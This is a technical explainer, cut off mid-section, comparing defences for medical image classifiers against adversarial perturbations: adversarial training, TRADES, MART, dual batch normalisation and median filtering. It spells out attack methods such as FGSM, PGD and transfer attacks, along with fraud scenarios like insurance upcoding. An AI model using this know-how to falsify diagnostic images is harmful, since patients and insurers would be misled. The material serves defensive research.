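# Defending medical image classifiers against adversarial inputs: adversarial training, denoising and generative purification compared

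## What adversarial inputs are and where the three defences act

A clinical image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a close-up of a mole, and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers. Almost all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers run thousands of images with known diagnoses through it, measure the error (the "loss") and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Many teams start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and continue training it on medical images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) examined the security of such programs when the US Food and Drug Administration had just approved the first one that may diagnose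 without a clinician's input.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes how a small, carefully designed change to an input can completely alter the output and produce a wrong answer with high confidence. In its example, a classifier labels a photograph of a benign mole benign with more than 99% confidence. After an attack that changes no pixel by more than a tiny amount, the classifier labels the photograph malignant with 100% confidence.

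*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) uses the term only for changes that aim to preserve what the image shows, so that a healthy lung is still a healthy lung, while changing the classifier's output. Cruder fraud, such as swapping in another patient's scan, falls outside this definition and is easier to catch. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that retinas, chests and skin are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could therefore expose a swapped scan, but not an adversarial example, by comparing it with the patient's earlier scans.

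### Budgets, norms and a worked example

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of an adversarial input. The attacked image is x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change. The distance between the two images is at most ε, the attacker's perturbation budget, and the classifier's answer for x + δ differs from the true label.

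The ℓ∞ norm of a change δ to an image is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker shifts every pixel of a 224×224 grey image by 1/255, one step on an 8-bit brightness scale. The ℓ∞ norm of that change is 0.004 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.88. Shifting only one pixel by 0.88 gives the same ℓ2 norm, but the ℓ∞ norm is then 0.88 and the change shows as a dot. Medical studies mostly use ℓ∞, and a budget quoted without a norm is normally an ℓ∞ budget.

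Why so small a change can do so much is easiest to see in the simplest classifier there is, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score to a disease probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels. Let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and let the score for some patient be 1, which is a disease probability of 73%. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255 and brightens every pixel that has a negative one by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by a trivial amount, but all of them push the same way:

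(1/255) × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 1.97

The score drops from 1 to about −0.97, and the probability of disease from 73% to about 27%. (The sum ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has n pixels and the weights have a mean absolute value of m, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. If all the weights in the example have size 0.01 and each pixel randomly moves up or down by 1/255, the score typically moves by about 0.009, which is 224 times less than the adversarial change. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier that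 distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, though people can still read the digits.

It is doubtful that the same explanation holds for deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that they too behave almost linearly around a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The example shows how thousands of tiny changes add up, but it does not fully explain why a deep network fails.

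### The standard attacks and what the attacker must know

For a deep network nobody can read the weights off pixel by pixel, so the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

On the linear classifier, this gives exactly the perturbation worked out above. On a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one large step often misses the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore starts at a random point within the budget and takes many small steps, pulling the image back after any step that leaves the budget. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) used PGD with 20 steps of ε/10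 each, along with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is much the same but without the random start.

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which has ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions, replaces the usual loss with the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others. This matters because the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero when a network is almost certain of its answer, and may become exactly zero in finite computer arithmetic. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a defended network for small photographs against which PGD was ineffective because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which does not change its answers, restored the gradient and revealed far lower robustness. Researchers use the term gradient masking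 for cases like this, where the errors still exist but the gradient does not lead the attack to them.

The Square attack needs no gradient. It tries square-shaped changes to an image, submits each altered version to the classifier and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. Croce and Hein combined Square, run with 5,000 queries per image, with two self-tuning versions of PGD and a fourth attack called FAB. The resulting set, AutoAttack, is fixed and needs no hand-tuning, and they proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. One of the PGD versions uses a formula that includes the third and fourth highest class scores. Many clinical classifiers have only two classes (disease or no disease), so a tester has to replace that part of AutoAttack for them.

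All the gradient attacks assume a white-box attacker, one who has the classifier's parameters. A black-box attacker lacks them and must either query the classifier, as Square does, or compute the attack on a substitute model and send the result to the real one. The second method, called transfer, works because networks built for the same task tend to share weaknesses. In the 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, accuracy on untouched images was 91.0% for retinal photographs, 94.9% for chest X-rays and 87.6% for skin images. White-box PGD with a budget of 0.02 reduced all three to 0%. Attacks computed on a separately trained network of the same design were almost as effective on retinal photographs, reducing accuracy to 0.01%, but less effective on chest X-rays (15.1%) and skin images (37.9%).

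### How studies keep score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, with any defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack at a stated budget. This figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack at that budget, because a better attack could lower it.

A higher attack success rate is worse for the classifier, and definitions of the rate vary. Some researchers count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) counts every image that it gets wrong afterwards, so a classifier with 20% errors on clean images would start with a "success rate" of 20%. For convolutional networks (the older standard design for images) on chest X-rays, the paper reports an average of 79.6% for white-box attacks and 52.8% for transfer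 attacks. These networks were trained on everyday photographs, with no further training on the medical images, so many of the successes may be errors that the networks would have made anyway.

Robust accuracy can mislead too. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, attacked three cancer classifiers with PGD. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. Each attacked figure is close to 100% minus the clean one, probably because the attack flipped nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, which became right. If so, the CT classifier's higher accuracy under attack doesn't show that it was more robust, and an attacker who left the wrong answers alone would have brought all three classifiers close to zero accuracy.

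AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a diseased image scores above a healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. It can reveal that a classifier with high accuracy separates diseased from healthy images poorly. The X-ray classifier of Ma and colleagues labelled 94% of clean images correctly, but its AUC was only 0.61. This can happen when most test images are healthy and the classifier rarely reports disease. An attack can push the AUC far below 0.5, and at zero every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one.

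### Why medical classifiers proved easier to fool

Ma and colleagues varied the budget on the same three kinds of image to find the point at which nearly every attack succeeds. At a nominal 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and X-rays and to 0.43% on skin images. FGSM, the weaker attack, reduced it to 30% on skin images. They noted that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. This comparison probably overstates how much harder everyday photographs are to attack, because the 8/255 figure comes from earlier work on targeted attacks, in which the attacker must reach one chosen wrong class, whereas any wrong answer counted against the medical classifiers.

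They offer two explanations. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, and in some of them the pixels to which the output is most sensitive cover a larger area than in ordinary photographs. They put more emphasis on the second, which is that a network built to sort photographs into a thousand classes has far more capacity than it needs to separate two diagnoses. Training then leaves a loss that rises very steeply around each image, so a small change to the image causes a large error. Plots of the loss around individual images are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Training networks of several sizes on the same scans would test it more directly. The number of classes also mattered. At a nominal perturbation size of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM fell from 16% with two chest diagnoses to 3% with four.

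Ma and colleagues' budget of 1/255 is nominal because they rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so if they applied the budget after rescaling, it amounts to half a brightness step, which an 8-bit file could not store accurately. Budgets in medical studies commonly run from about 0.0015 to 8/255 (0.031), a twentyfold spread before any such correction, and comparing results is of little use until the budgets are on the same scale.

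| Study | Budget as given | Pixel range | Budget on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | −1 to 1 | 0.5/255 (0.002) |
| Joel and colleagues | 0.004 | 0 to 1 (assumed) | 1/255 (0.004) |
| Finlayson and colleagues, 2018 | 0.02 | 0 to 1 (assumed) | 5.1/255 (0.02) |
| Curl and colleagues | 2/255 to 32/255 | −1 to 1 | 1/255 to 16/255 (0.004 to 0.063) |

The first and last rows are correct only if the budget applied to the rescaled image. Where the pixel range is assumed, the converted figure would be half as large if the pixels actually ran from −1 to 1.

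### Who might gain

The *Science* article attributes the motives for attacks mainly to how American health care is paid for. Providers earn more when an insurer accepts a claim, and insurers save money when they refuse one. The article cites an estimate that medical fraud was already a $250 billion industry. Upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, is widespread. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reason that if an insurer required a melanoma classifier's confirmation before paying to remove a mole, a dishonest clinic might first submit images of other patients' moles and then, once the insurer checked identities, add adversarial noise to its images. A company running a drug trial could add noise to the scans taken after treatment to produce the measured improvement it wanted. The 2018 paper also considers an insurer that alters mildly positive retinal images so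 that fewer patients qualify for surgery.

These were scenarios, and in March 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that such attacks had yet to be found in health care. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* that the worst case may represent real medical use poorly, so they estimate how often a classifier stays correct under random, ordinary damage instead. A network that classified 90.7% of clean tissue images correctly stayed correct only 40.2% of the time under motion blur. That may well be the more urgent number for a hospital with no plausible attacker, but it doesn't measure how the network would perform against someone with money at stake who can choose the perturbation.

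### Where the three defences act

A scan goes from the scanner to an archive, then to the computer that runs the classifier. The classifier's score goes to a clinician, an insurer or a trial database. The attacker alters the image at some point before it reaches the classifier.

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself before it goes into use. Developers replace training images with attacked versions and otherwise train as normal. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) derives this procedure. Denoising pre-processing puts a filter or a trained denoiser between the image archive and the classifier to remove the perturbation from each image. Generative purification also acts between the archive and the classifier, but it replaces the image with a close one produced by a model of how normal inputs look. Rewriting the image carries a specifically medical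 risk, according to Dong and colleagues, because the diagnostic evidence may occupy only a few pixels and be removed along with the noise. Detecting attacked images and refusing to classify them is a different approach, since it yields no diagnosis for the images it catches.

Where a defence acts affects what a test of it can show. For example, a crude filter in front of the linear classifier above could replace each 2×2 block of pixels with the block's average. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, that three weights in each block share a sign and the fourth has the opposite one, and that the clean image is smooth enough to pass through the filter unchanged. A defence-unaware attacker computes the perturbation for the bare classifier, and the averaging cancels much of it. The score moves by 0.49 instead of 1.97, and the disease probability falls only to 62%. A defence-aware attacker shifts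 all four pixels of a block in the same direction, which averaging leaves intact. The score then moves by 0.98 and the probability falls to 50%, the threshold for a changed diagnosis. The filter therefore halves the score change an attacker can cause, but a test using only the defence-unaware attacker would suggest that it cuts the change to a quarter.

Calling an attack "white-box" does not establish whether it accounts for the defence. Adversarial training puts the defence in the classifier's parameters, so an attacker who has them is also attacking the defence. With a filter or a purifier, a study can give the attacker every parameter of the classifier and still leave the defence out of the attack. A defence that fails this test is not robust, but passing shows only that perturbations made for the undefended classifier do not survive it. Even an attack on the whole system can fail without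 the system being robust, because the added component may mask the gradient. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers, and robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, including 13 where it was lower by more than 10%.

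## Adversarial training: the algorithm and what theory predicts about its cost

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each image within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with diagnoses y, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the maximum loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget, even an untested one, could change a diagnosis. Developers only approximate this, and only on training images, so new patients' images may still be unprotected.

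For a linear classifier, the inner maximization has an exact solution, which is the perturbation that lowered a patient's score by 1.97 in the earlier example. If that patient has the disease, the perturbation raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.29. Adversarial training reduces this higher loss, partly by shrinking the weights, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss on the unperturbed input.

### One training step

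A deep network has no such formula, so developers run PGD inside the training loop. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained a 50-layer network this way on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and used a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), with ten PGD steps of size 0.0025 and 64 images per batch.

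Each training update begins with a ten-step attack that moves a pixel by 0.0025 per step and by at most 0.005 in total. Two upward steps take a pixel from 0.500 to 0.505. A third would take it to 0.5075, so the projection sets it back to 0.505. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.5025. Without projection, ten steps could move a pixel by 0.025, five times the limit. After the tenth step, the developer holds the perturbation fixed and uses the gradient of the loss to update the network's parameters. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

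Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, so this last adjustment isn't obviously the right one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* justifies it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

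The same paper tested whether PGD gets near the maximum loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. Other gradient attacks are therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, although an isolated point with one could still exist. Training with the one-step FGSM attack was unreliable at large perturbation budgets because the networks learned to handle FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to work about as well. Medical budgets are often small, but Ma and colleagues found very steep loss surfaces around medical images, so a team would have to test FGSM training before relying on it.

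Network size also matters. In the experiments on handwritten digits, a small network that could learn the task with normal training assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. Larger networks did better, and extra capacity gave ordinarily trained networks some resistance to one-step attacks. This counts against Ma and colleagues' suggestion that medical classifiers are easy to fool because they have too much capacity. The results don't refute that suggestion, because the data were different, but they are a reason not to shrink a medical network before training it adversarially.

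### Training cost

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Ten inner steps add ten more of each, so the total is eleven times as many. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used seven steps for small everyday photographs, which requires eight times as many passes as ordinary training, and forty for digits, which requires 41 times as many. If an ordinary run takes a day, a ten-step adversarial run takes up to eleven days, or somewhat less if loading images takes up much of the original day. The finished network is the same size as an ordinarily trained one, so it classifies a scan just as fast.

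A second network that produces the perturbation directly can replace the inner loop and save time. Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian (2023) built such a generator for non-medical images in *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training*, and they reported overfitting as a limitation. The generator needs fewer passes than a long PGD loop, but the protection depends on its design and settings.

### What TRADES and MART change in the loss

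Standard adversarial training uses only the attacked images and gives the developer no direct control over clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two, so if a classifier gets 8% of clean images wrong and an attacker can flip another 20%, its robust error is 28%. TRADES has a separate loss term for each part. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second penalises the difference between the classifier's probabilities for the clean image and the attacked one, which pushes the boundary away from the data. A multiplier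 λ sets the balance between the terms, and in the form below a larger λ favours robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case where no balance between clean accuracy and robustness is satisfactory. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the true class alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that learns every strip makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always move an input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. The most robust classifier possible ignores the input and always answers "positive", which gives 50% error on both clean and attacked inputs.

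Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) developed MART from an experiment described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the 13% of training images that it misclassified. When they retrained the network without attacking those images, robustness fell sharply, but leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked made little difference. MART therefore uses the same consistency penalty as TRADES but multiplies it by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of the clean image. The penalty for an image with p_y(x) = 0.2 gets eight times the weight of the penalty for one with p_y(x) = 0.9.

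In the table, x′ is the attacked image, CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. BCE adds a term to CE that penalises a high probability for the most probable wrong class. The pass counts assume ten inner steps.

| Training method | Loss for one image | Passes compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CE(p(x), y) | 1 |
| Standard adversarial | CE(p(x′), y) | 11 |
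| TRADES | CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) | about 12 |
| MART | BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)) | about 12 |

With only two classes, the extra term in MART's BCE loss equals CE, because the probability of the wrong class is one minus that of the right class. BCE is then just twice CE. MART still gives extra weight to images that the network appears to misclassify, but whether this helps in medicine depends on how accurate the labels are. Han and colleagues, for instance, counted most uncertain findings in CheXpert as positive, so some of these images may have the wrong label.

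### Dual batch normalisation and the choice at inference

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the batch average from the values passing through it, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. Dual batch normalisation keeps two sets of these layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while both kinds of image share all the other parameters. Han and colleagues write the objective as

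min over θ′, γ, γ′ of E [ L(θ′, γ; x, y) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y) ]

where γ stands for the clean normalisation layers, γ′ for the adversarial ones and θ′ for everything else. Each batch needs a clean pass as well as the attacked ones, so ten inner steps cost about twelve times as much as ordinary training.

Their explanation begins with what a small perturbation does to the loss:

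L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L + ½ δᵀHδ

The second term depends on the slope of the loss and the third on its curvature H. Adversarial training reduces both along with the loss itself, which flattens the loss surface around each image. Han and colleagues argue that with a single set of normalisation layers the surface becomes too smooth, and that the network stops responding to faint features that help diagnosis. In the dual version, the slope and curvature terms act on γ′ and θ′ but not on γ, so the clean path can stay sensitive to these features.

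They compared the activity of different layers on 202 chest X-rays. After adversarial training with single normalisation, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried roughly the same information, as if the network had become shallower. In the dual network, only the adversarial path showed this pattern. This fits their explanation but does not establish that the similarity between layers causes the loss of accuracy. It also means that the clean path resembles an ordinary network, which is vulnerable to attacks.

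Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured both paths on CIFAR-10. The adversarial layers gave 82.8% clean accuracy and 46.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the clean layers gave 94.9% and 0.1%. They also questioned the original reason for the method, that clean and attacked images have such different averages and spreads that mixing them harms training. When they calculated the averages and spreads from both kinds of image together and kept only the learned scale and shift separate, robust accuracy was nearly the same (44.6%). They view clean accuracy and robustness as two tasks that need partly different parameters.

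A hospital does not know which images somebody has attacked, so it has to send all of them through the same set of layers, either clean or adversarial. Han and colleagues report AUCs that did not differ significantly from those of ordinary training, but the main text of their article does not state which set of layers produced them. They attribute the preserved accuracy to the clean layers and the robustness to the adversarial ones. If they measured the AUCs through the clean layers, those AUCs describe a classifier that may have almost no protection. Sending only suspicious images through the adversarial layers would require a detector, which an attacker could then target.

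### A construction in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for some data no training method can avoid a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Their artificial data have two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the true class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise. Each of the d weak features is random noise with standard deviation 1 around a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class.

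A single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but when η = 3/√d, the sign of the weak features' average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. If there are as many weak features as pixels in a 224×224 image, η is only 0.013. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.027, toward the wrong class makes the average look like that class, so a classifier that relies on the average is right only about 0.1% of the time.

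The theorem applies to every classifier on these data if p is below 1 and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − e, robust accuracy is at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this limit is 19 times the clean error rate, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The figure of 19% follows from counting 100 typical patients. In five of them, the strong feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make only one error, so it must follow the weak features against the strong one in at least four of these five. For the 95 patients whose strong feature is right, the attacker shifts the weak features to the other class. Each altered image then looks exactly like an unaltered image with a misleading strong feature from the opposite class, so the classifier wrongly follows the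 weak features at least four times in five. At most 19 of the 95 remain correct. When the attacker shifts the weak features of the other five patients, every feature indicates the wrong class, and a classifier that made its one permitted error on their unaltered images gets them all wrong.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right for 95% of patients with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarially training a linear classifier leads to this solution, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. In this construction, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by between four and five points.

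For medical images, the theorem matters only when a classifier's clean accuracy exceeds what it could achieve from features that the attacker cannot alter. An enlarged heart changes an outline that pixel shifts of 1/255 cannot redraw, so accuracy and robustness may conflict little. A conflict is more likely when a diagnosis depends on faint texture across a lung. Real features are also correlated and do not divide into one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, and a figure for a real data set would need estimates of p and η. The result therefore makes a trade-off plausible for subtle findings, but it does not predict 19% for any X-ray classifier.

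### Robust learning can need more images

The conflict in that construction remains even with unlimited training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a different problem, where a classifier can be both robust and accurate but finding it takes more training images. In their main model, each image is the average image of its class plus random noise. The two class averages are negatives of each other, with pixel values of typical size 1, and the noise is much larger, on the order of d^(1/4) for d pixels.

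In this model, a single labelled image is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, a number of images proportional to ε²√d is enough. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d images, up to a constant, no learning algorithm can be expected to do better than guessing. If ε is 0.25, then ε²√d is 14 for a 224×224 image and 28 for a 448×448 image. Because the constants are unknown, these figures are not estimates of how many scans to collect, but the number needed grows with the resolution and with the square of ε. When ε is below about 0.017 at 224×224, one image is still enough for 99% robust accuracy.

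The perturbation budget here is measured relative to the size of the class averages, not the full brightness range. If diseased and healthy scans differ only slightly at a typical pixel, a perturbation of 1/255 may be large on this scale, which is a reason to take the result seriously for medical images even though their noise is not independent from pixel to pixel.

Schmidt and colleagues also give a counterexample in which every pixel is either −1 or +1. Rounding each pixel then removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so robust learning needs no extra data. Such images resemble handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, more than they resemble X-rays. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, also reports that the number of images needed depends on the distribution of the data. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the attacked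 training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean test images.

Many medical data sets are far smaller than CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The knee MRI set that Han and colleagues used has 3,081 slices from 917 scans, and slices from the same scan add less information than slices from different patients. Even a large collection may contain few examples of one disease. About 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumonia, or roughly 4,600 of the X-rays used for training. Han and colleagues suggest this scarcity is one reason their adversarially trained networks did worse on pneumonia.

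Results on small data sets conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. On medical images, Han and colleagues found the largest losses in clean accuracy on the small sets. Tsipras and colleagues expect a benefit only when a good classifier should ignore the perturbations anyway, which is probably truer of digits than of scans with faint lesions.

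### Adaptations for medical data

Hospitals often have large image archives but few expert labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses Schmidt and colleagues' model to show that unlabelled images can supply the extra data that robustness requires. A developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the rest, and then trains adversarially on everything. The consistency penalty in TRADES needs no diagnosis, so it can also be applied to unlabelled scans. Wang and colleagues extended MART to use unlabelled data too. These experiments used everyday photographs. In a medical archive, a first classifier that misses a rare disease would mislabel those scans, and the final classifier would be trained on the wrong labels.

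A second adaptation replaces the fixed budget with one for each image. *MMA Training* (2018) explains that a fixed budget is too small for images with a large margin, or distance to the decision boundary, and too large for those with a small one. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) applies the idea to medical images by moving the boundary away from the training images as training proceeds. *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs* (2022) extends it to outlining organs and detecting structures. That method stores an estimated margin for every training image, which starts small and grows in fixed steps, and aims to keep attacked images from ever crossing the true boundary between classes. *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification* (2024) instead compares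 how much the attack raises each image's loss with the average rise, and gives larger perturbations to the more stable images.

Setting a separate perturbation budget for each image could keep the perturbation from erasing the difference between classes in borderline diagnoses, as it does with the alternating strips. But borderline images would then get the least protection, and an attacker can choose those images.

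Medical image–text models patterned on CLIP, a general model, turn an image and a set of written labels into lists of numbers and choose the label whose list is most similar to the image's. A user can add a diagnosis by typing it. Adversarial training from scratch would take a lot of computation at this scale, so developers fine-tune only the image part. TeCoA does this with labels: PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the image's list less similar to that of its correct label, and fine-tuning restores the similarity. FARE uses no text or labels, so it would suit an unlabelled hospital archive. It keeps the numbers for the attacked image close to those the original model produced for the clean one.

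*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that TeCoA originally used two PGD steps for ten rounds through the data, but that ten steps for two rounds worked better. By the count above, this also takes less compute, equivalent to 22 ordinary rounds instead of 30. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and FARE was more robust on other data sets. This slightly favours FARE for diagnoses that were not part of fine-tuning, but the comparison did not use medical images.

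### Why protection depends on the training perturbation

The min–max objective trains a model only against the perturbations allowed in its inner maximization. The digit network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained at a budget of 0.3, did as well or better at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. Han and colleagues trained at 0.005, a quarter of the budget in Finlayson and colleagues' attacks and less than a sixth of 8/255.

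Protection also depends on the norm used in training. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.88 could concentrate the whole perturbation on a 10×10 patch over a lesion and change each pixel there by 0.088. This is nearly 18 times the largest per-pixel change in Han and colleagues' training, even though a perturbation allowed in that training could have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.28 on their 256×256 images. The digit network did also resist fairly large ℓ2 attacks, and Zhao and colleagues found that some protection transferred between the two norms. But the training objective does not guarantee this transfer, so each new kind of perturbation needs its own test.

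The attacker's goal can also differ from the one used in training. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, found that image–text models fine-tuned against attacks on specific classes, including TeCoA and FARE, were poor at resisting attacks on broader categories. An attacker who wants to change "kit fox" to a non-canine animal uses a different perturbation from one who wants any other species. The medical equivalent might be an attack that makes the classifier label any lung disease as normal.

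Training at a larger budget can make a classifier unable to detect faint lesions. Suppose a lesion is brighter than the tissue around it by 0.01. With a budget of 0.005, an attacker can remove this contrast by darkening the lesion and brightening its surroundings. If the contrast is the only sign of disease, training at this budget or above forces the classifier to give the same answer with and without the lesion.

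## Denoising filters and trained denoisers: how they work and what can be guaranteed

Denoising pre-processing assumes that the perturbation is fine-grained noise and that the diagnosis depends on larger structures. This holds for an enlarged heart, because smoothing across a few pixels barely moves the heart's outline, but not for small lesions. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) warn in *MedRDF* that resizing or compression that is harmless in an ordinary photograph may erase such lesions.

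The perturbation can also be coarse. In the linear example, it follows the signs of the classifier's weights, and neighbouring weights can have the same sign over a wide area.

### What the classical filters remove and keep

A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the square centred on it. The patch below comes from an imaginary mammogram with brightness values from 0 to 255. An attacker has raised one pixel from 101 to 140. The pixel with value 190 is a real microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer.

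```
100  102  101  103  101  102
101  140  103  102  190  104
102  100  104  101  103  105
```

The nine values around the altered pixel, in order, are 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 104 and 140, so the filter replaces 140 with 102. Those around the microcalcification are 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 103, 104, 105 and 190, so the filter replaces 190 with 103. The filter therefore removes both the alteration and the microcalcification. It would also remove a speck of 2×2 pixels, because no 3×3 window contains more than four of the speck's pixels. A 3×3 speck would lose its corners.

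A median filter's window affects what it removes. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a median filter with a 2×2 window that takes the larger of the two middle values. This filter removes a single bright pixel or a dark speck two pixels wide, but leaves a trace of a bright speck that size.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains that median filters work well against isolated black and white pixels and keep edges sharp. Most attacks on medical classifiers instead change every pixel slightly. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a flat area by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern. In every 3×3 window, the centre and the four corners change by the same amount. They make up five of the nine values, so the median equals the centre pixel and the filter removes none of the perturbation.

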